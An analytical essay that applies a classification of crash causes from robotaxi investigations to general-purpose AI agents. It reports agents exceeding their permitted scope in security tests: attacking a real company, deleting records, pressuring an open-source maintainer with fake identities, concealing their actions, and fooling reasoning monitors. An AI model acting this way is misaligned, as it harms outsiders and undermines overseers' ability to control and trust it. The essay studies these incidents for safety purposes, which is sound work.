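A high share of crashes in ordinary conditions doesn't show that ordinary situations cause most crashes, because most driving also takes place in those conditions and a strange event can look ordinary in the recorded fields. The first towed-pickup collision, for example, would appear as a mid-morning crash in which the front left of a car going straight ahead touched a pickup. No field would record that the pickup was facing backwards with its wheels turned.

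The written narratives could contain such details, and sometimes a cause, but Palit and colleagues searched them only for each vehicle's level of automation. Even a close reading might not have helped much. For the pole crash, NHTSA's published report gives the time, the car's direction of travel and the fact that its front hit a pole on the right side of an alley. The four conditions that explain the crash appear only in the recall filing.

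Crash records describe circumstances better than causes, partly because circumstances are easier to establish. People at the scene can observe the lighting, the speed limit and the damage, and two people will usually describe them the same way. Establishing a cause takes longer, and a company has to report the crash whether or not it has found one. To show that a requirement was missing, the company would also have to disclose its requirements, which companies treat as confidential and which opposing lawyers would want to read.

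Asking companies for the cause may not be enough. In each of its first six recall filings, including the flood report published by NHTSA, Waymo entered "not reported" in the cause field or left it blank, so researchers can't use that field to count causes in these filings.

### An ordinary hazard near a school

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, according to Claims Journal. Waymo said the child had suddenly come out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

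A child running into the road is one of the most familiar hazards in driving, so it is very unlikely that nobody at Waymo had considered it. The harder question is how fast a car should go past parked vehicles near a school. Braking over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed. On Waymo's figures that amount was about 17² − 6² = 253, in mph squared. A car that began braking at the same point from 16 mph would have reached the child at

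√(16² − 253) ≈ 2 mph

Based on the rounded figures, a 1 mph difference in approach speed would have removed most of the speed at impact.

Even this everyday crash is difficult to classify without Waymo's documents. If Waymo had a rule for places where parked vehicles can hide children, and the rule allowed 17 mph, the requirement may have been wrong. If the rule called for a lower speed and the software didn't apply it, the crash was a performance failure. If Waymo had no such rule, a requirement was missing. It is also possible that 17 mph was a reasonable speed and the car met every sound requirement.

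### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's failures should be judged against the distance its cars drive. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Rivers.

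The differences are large, and the count includes crashes in which another driver was at fault. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. An average that includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking is easier to beat than the average for sober drivers in new cars.

The record is also too short to support many conclusions about deaths. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Koopman suggested two test distances for a rate that low, and even the shorter one is slightly more than the record's 270 million miles.

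Earlier comparisons found that automated cars crashed more often than conventional ones. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that automated test cars crashed once every 42,017 miles, compared with once every 500,000 miles or so for conventional vehicles. According to Palit and colleagues, that estimate came from a study of only 26 crashes. The technology has also improved enormously since then. In addition, companies testing in California had to report minor collisions, which human drivers often don't report. Comparing injury crashes reduces this bias, because people are more likely to report those.

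A low crash rate doesn't show what causes the remaining crashes. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins said that the company makes roads safer by reducing crashes that result from human impairment, distraction or error. Many of those crashes happen in familiar situations. If Waymo's cars avoid them, a larger share of the remaining crashes should happen in unusual scenes or be caused by other road users. This is the same effect as in the improved software above, and it is the best argument that missing requirements may eventually cause most failures. Nobody has tested this prediction on Waymo's crashes.

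A particular defect may also need fixing even when a system compares favourably with human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided to go ahead with the school bus recall.

### When the parts have no separate specifications

Most of the classifications above rely on the driving system having separate parts. Waymo could trace the pickup collisions to a wrong prediction because engineers could compare the software's prediction with what the pickup did. It could explain the school bus violations because the software had calculated that the car was in another vehicle's way. A single end-to-end network may not produce these intermediate results. Developers can train it to also report the objects it detects, but its decision may not have depended on those reports. Investigators would then struggle to tell whether the car predicted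 the pickup's movement incorrectly or predicted it correctly and chose a bad path.

End-to-end design also removes a layer of requirements. Engineers building a separate predictor might specify how accurately it must forecast the motion of towed vehicles. With a single network, the requirements apply only to the whole car, so analysts lose a useful level of description between "avoid collisions" and the exact scene of a crash.

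The developer's release tests can partly replace the requirements on individual parts. For a crash involving an end-to-end system, an investigator could apply the four types as follows:

- **Specification gap:** no release test resembled the scene.
- **Wrong requirement:** a test resembled the scene, but its pass mark accepted unsafe behaviour.
- **Requirements conflict:** two tests resembled the scene, and no single behaviour could satisfy both.
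- **Performance failure:** a test with a sound pass mark resembled the scene, and the car still failed on the road.

This depends on judging whether a test was similar enough to the incident. A test with a school bus directly ahead may or may not count for a car that comes out of a side street beside the bus. But the tests have dates and results, so they are better evidence than anyone's later account of what the network was meant to do.

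The training method can also contain implicit requirements. Some networks learn by copying recorded human driving. If many of the recorded drivers roll through stop signs and the car does the same, it has copied its examples correctly, so the fault is closer to a wrong requirement than to a performance failure. Other networks learn by trial and error in simulation, guided by a score that engineers write. If the score deducts too little for entering a closed lane, that penalty is a wrong requirement, and an investigator with access to the score could find it.

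End-to-end systems leave more requirements unstated than systems with separate parts, so the second premise of the argument applies most strongly to them. But one large network might generalise better than a chain of smaller components, as Elluswamy expects at Tesla. If so, a system with fewer written requirements could fail less often in the situations those requirements leave out.

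## What carries over to general-purpose AI agents?

Even a driving system trained as one large network has a single job. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that does long tasks using software such as browsers, databases and programming tools. The same agent may book a gym class and then look for security flaws in a company network, so its developers can foresee a smaller share of the situations it will face than a robotaxi company can. Lessons from cars about how to rank rules, behave after a mistake and check new versions still apply to agents, but those that rely on a mapped area, a safe place to stop or a regulator's crash reports apply less well.

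### Who draws the comparison

In the 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew five lessons for AI. Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Failures are hard to predict, and statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. Models need continual maintenance, and developers have to consider how a failure affects everything around the machine. Cummings gives the same list in *Deploying AI* for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

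In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected lidar data that showed the bus correctly. An AI agent could make a similar mistake if a supplier's software changed after the agent's model was trained.

Part of Cummings's article is out of date. She wrote that a language model "may give you nonsense" while a self-driving car can kill you, but language models now also take actions. She also argued that language models lack judgement under uncertainty. Newer models often judge an unfamiliar situation correctly when asked about it, though they don't always act on that judgement.

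Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, cites a British defence standard that ties the safety case to "a given operating environment", and asks whether this works for environments that change and that nobody has fully defined. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman also asks who or what handles a departure from the specified environment. James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, reports that Koopman has since spoken about "embodied AI", which controls physical machines. Applying the argument to software agents is a further step, but Koopman's questions fit them at least as well.

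The think tank interface looks to the UK's rules on automated vehicles for ways to classify AI agents and assign liability. It notes that it is hard to decide who, if anyone, should be liable for harm that neither the developer nor the user intended or reasonably foresaw.

### Where agents differ from cars

A robotaxi company can exclude freeways from its operational design domain. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a limit on the accounts, files and networks it can reach. Such a limit can be easier to enforce than a rule against driving in snow, because a blocked connection stays blocked whether or not the model recognises the situation. But an agent confined to a few approved systems can't do much of the open-ended work people want from it.

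The limits may also need review whenever the model changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to give agents open internet access during cybersecurity tests so they could download tools. After an incident in July 2026, it acknowledged that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

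Road users share a traffic code, and much of it is visible on the road. Agents face a mix of computer-crime law, terms of service, company policy and good manners. Often the most important fact, whether anyone has authorised the agent to use a system, is not visible, and an agent can reach many systems it has no permission to use.

Stopping is difficult for both automated cars and AI agents. Cummings describes a traffic jam around 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre. An agent that halts rarely blocks anyone's way, but it may halt between two steps that belong together, such as copying records into a new database and deleting them from the old one. Some agents can't stop even when they try. Anthropic described four incidents in September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did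 so after it tried and failed to abort its task.

Responsibility for fixing an agent is also more divided. Waymo had new software in every car 16 days after one hit a utility pole. A model developer can replace a model it hosts, but its customers write their own instructions, connect their own tools and decide what the agent may access. If the developer has released the model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

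Robotaxi companies must report crashes and safety defects to NHTSA. California and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to report some serious incidents, but the laws cover a much narrower range of events. UK AISI disclosed its July incident voluntarily, and The Record reports that this announcement and similar ones by companies raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

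An agent's mistakes may also leave less obvious evidence than a damaged car. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed another from January 2026 and discovered it only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

When an incident involving an agent does come to light, the evidence can be better than for a crash. Researchers can restart the agent from a saved point, change one fact and see whether it behaves differently. Crash investigators can seldom run this counterfactual test so directly.

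### Deleted records at the wrong company

Another of Anthropic's four incidents looks like a specification gap. Claude Opus 4.7 was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and a real company had a similar name. In four runs the model attacked the real company, including by downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

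The model correctly identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched and the network could reach it. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the missing instruction mattered by the counterfactual test.

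Whether this counts as a requirements gap depends on whose requirements are meant. The people who built the exercise specified a fictional target and did not consider that the model might reach a real company. They wrongly assumed that it had no internet access, which made the omission seem harmless. But Anthropic, which developed the model, criticised the model for not checking whether it was authorised, which suggests that the company expected such a check. By that standard, this was a performance failure. The question hardly arises with a robotaxi, because one company writes nearly all of its requirements.

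A smaller case has the same structure. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports that an agent in Australia, whose user wanted a place in an early gym class, broke into the booking system and removed someone else's reservation. The user had not intended this, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "genie-like behavior". The user didn't specify how to get the place, but any sensible general rule against tampering with other people's bookings would have prohibited what the agent did.

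### An attack on a real software project

The UK AISI incident is harder to attribute to a missing requirement. The institute ran a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

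The agents' requirements arguably had a gap. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet connection, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, needed such instructions. The institute relied on this training much as Tesla relied on attentive drivers. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution.

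The follow-up experiments are strong evidence against this reading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, software condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

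After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. If the model had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for a simulated character, better evidence should have stopped it. The equivalent in a car would be correcting the perception software and seeing no change in the driving.

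The researchers next added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. The fall from 25 to 3 could mean that a requirement had been missing or that a reminder changed the model's behaviour. A speeding driver may slow down at a second speed limit sign even if the first was in place. Mythos 5 could state the relevant limit when asked, so the limit was not new to it. The three remaining attacks broke an explicit instruction, so they were performance failures under either explanation. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. An instruction from the user might also have worked better than one in a summary.

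AISI's incident is best classified as a performance failure by the developer's standards, and a gap in the evaluator's instructions made it more likely. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also treats alignment failures as a contributing cause.

It is less clear why the model's judgement failed to control its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the exercise's designers had made the maintainer up. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. If so, the requirement set by the training score was wrong. Anthropic looked for such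 a cause but found no definitive one, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined.

### Written principles as requirements

AI developers publish more of their requirements than robotaxi companies do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior", so it is the closest thing to a public requirements document for OpenAI's GPT models. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI admits the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so some performance failures are expected.

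OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", which is close to the definition of a specification gap. The company removed much of the detailed style guidance and organised the rest around five values, which ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An updated chain of command determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them.

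OpenAI asks its models to use judgement within limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". In such cases the model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has made.

Anthropic relies on judgement even more. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, it generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, explains the reasons for most of its guidance, and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

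The argument for judgement is strong where tasks are open-ended, because no list of rules could cover every situation an agent meets. Explaining the reasons for a principle can also help a model apply it to cases its authors never considered.

### Can anyone verify judgement?

The main objection is that a tester can check a rule more easily than a disposition to judge well. But a simple check can mislead, since a tester who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would often have heard the right answer. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and their actions was smaller when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

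Reading the model's reasoning is not a complete solution either. Anthropic's tests found that monitors that review this reasoning afterward would have missed a separate attack by Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Filters that block cyberattacks would have stopped the attack. These filters resemble the simple "checker" that Koopman recommends for cars, and they don't depend on the model judging its own situation correctly.

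Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Recent Anthropic models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, and they attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test.

One rule in OpenAI's revision bears directly on these incidents. Unless explicitly told otherwise, the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real", even if the task appears to be a simulation. A tester can build a scenario from this rule. Mowshowitz objects that it should cover all effects, not only side effects. This matters here because a model might regard the maintainer as the target of its task, in which case effects on the maintainer would not be side effects. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance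 in hard cases.

Rules don't guarantee compliance, as the three attacks against an explicit instruction show. But where an action could do serious or irreversible harm to outsiders, the limit is still worth both writing down and enforcing outside the model, even if judgement handles most other situations.

### Ranking, clean-up and regressions

Waymo's school bus violations came from ranking one reasonable aim above another, and agents face a similar choice between finishing a task and not affecting people outside it. OpenAI's Model Spec makes such rankings explicit. Users can override its user-level principles but not its root-level ones. In October OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, a change Mowshowitz regrets. Training still has to make the model follow a written ranking, as with Waymo's software at closed freeway lanes.

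Developers also need requirements for what an agent does after a mistake. Cruise's car caused further harm by moving before it had located the person it had hit. In the UK AISI replications, models that stopped attacking typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer. During the original exercise, later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

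Telling an agent to clean up after itself would be risky, though. The agent in the UK AISI incident edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when somebody publicly challenged its malicious code. A safer requirement would be for the agent to stop, leave the evidence alone and tell a person exactly what has happened, so that the person can decide what to undo.

The lesson about regressions also applies to general-purpose agents, but a new version's failures need careful interpretation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

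| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
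| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, so the higher attack rates of its successors, including GPT-6 Astra, may partly reflect greater capability rather than a regression. A perfect score from a model that couldn't carry out the attack is poor evidence of restraint. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that its tools' responses were fabricated.

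Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which suggests a rate below about 1% by the 3/m rule. But these were 100 scenarios run three times each, so if repeated runs add little new information, the limit is closer to 3%. Either limit applies only to scenarios like these. In Anthropic's own simulation, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 1% or less in the table.

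These percentages can't be converted into a rate for everyday use. Waymo can compare its injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but agents' tasks have no common unit like the mile. Hours don't work either, because an hour spent attacking a test network isn't comparable to an hour spent booking gym classes.
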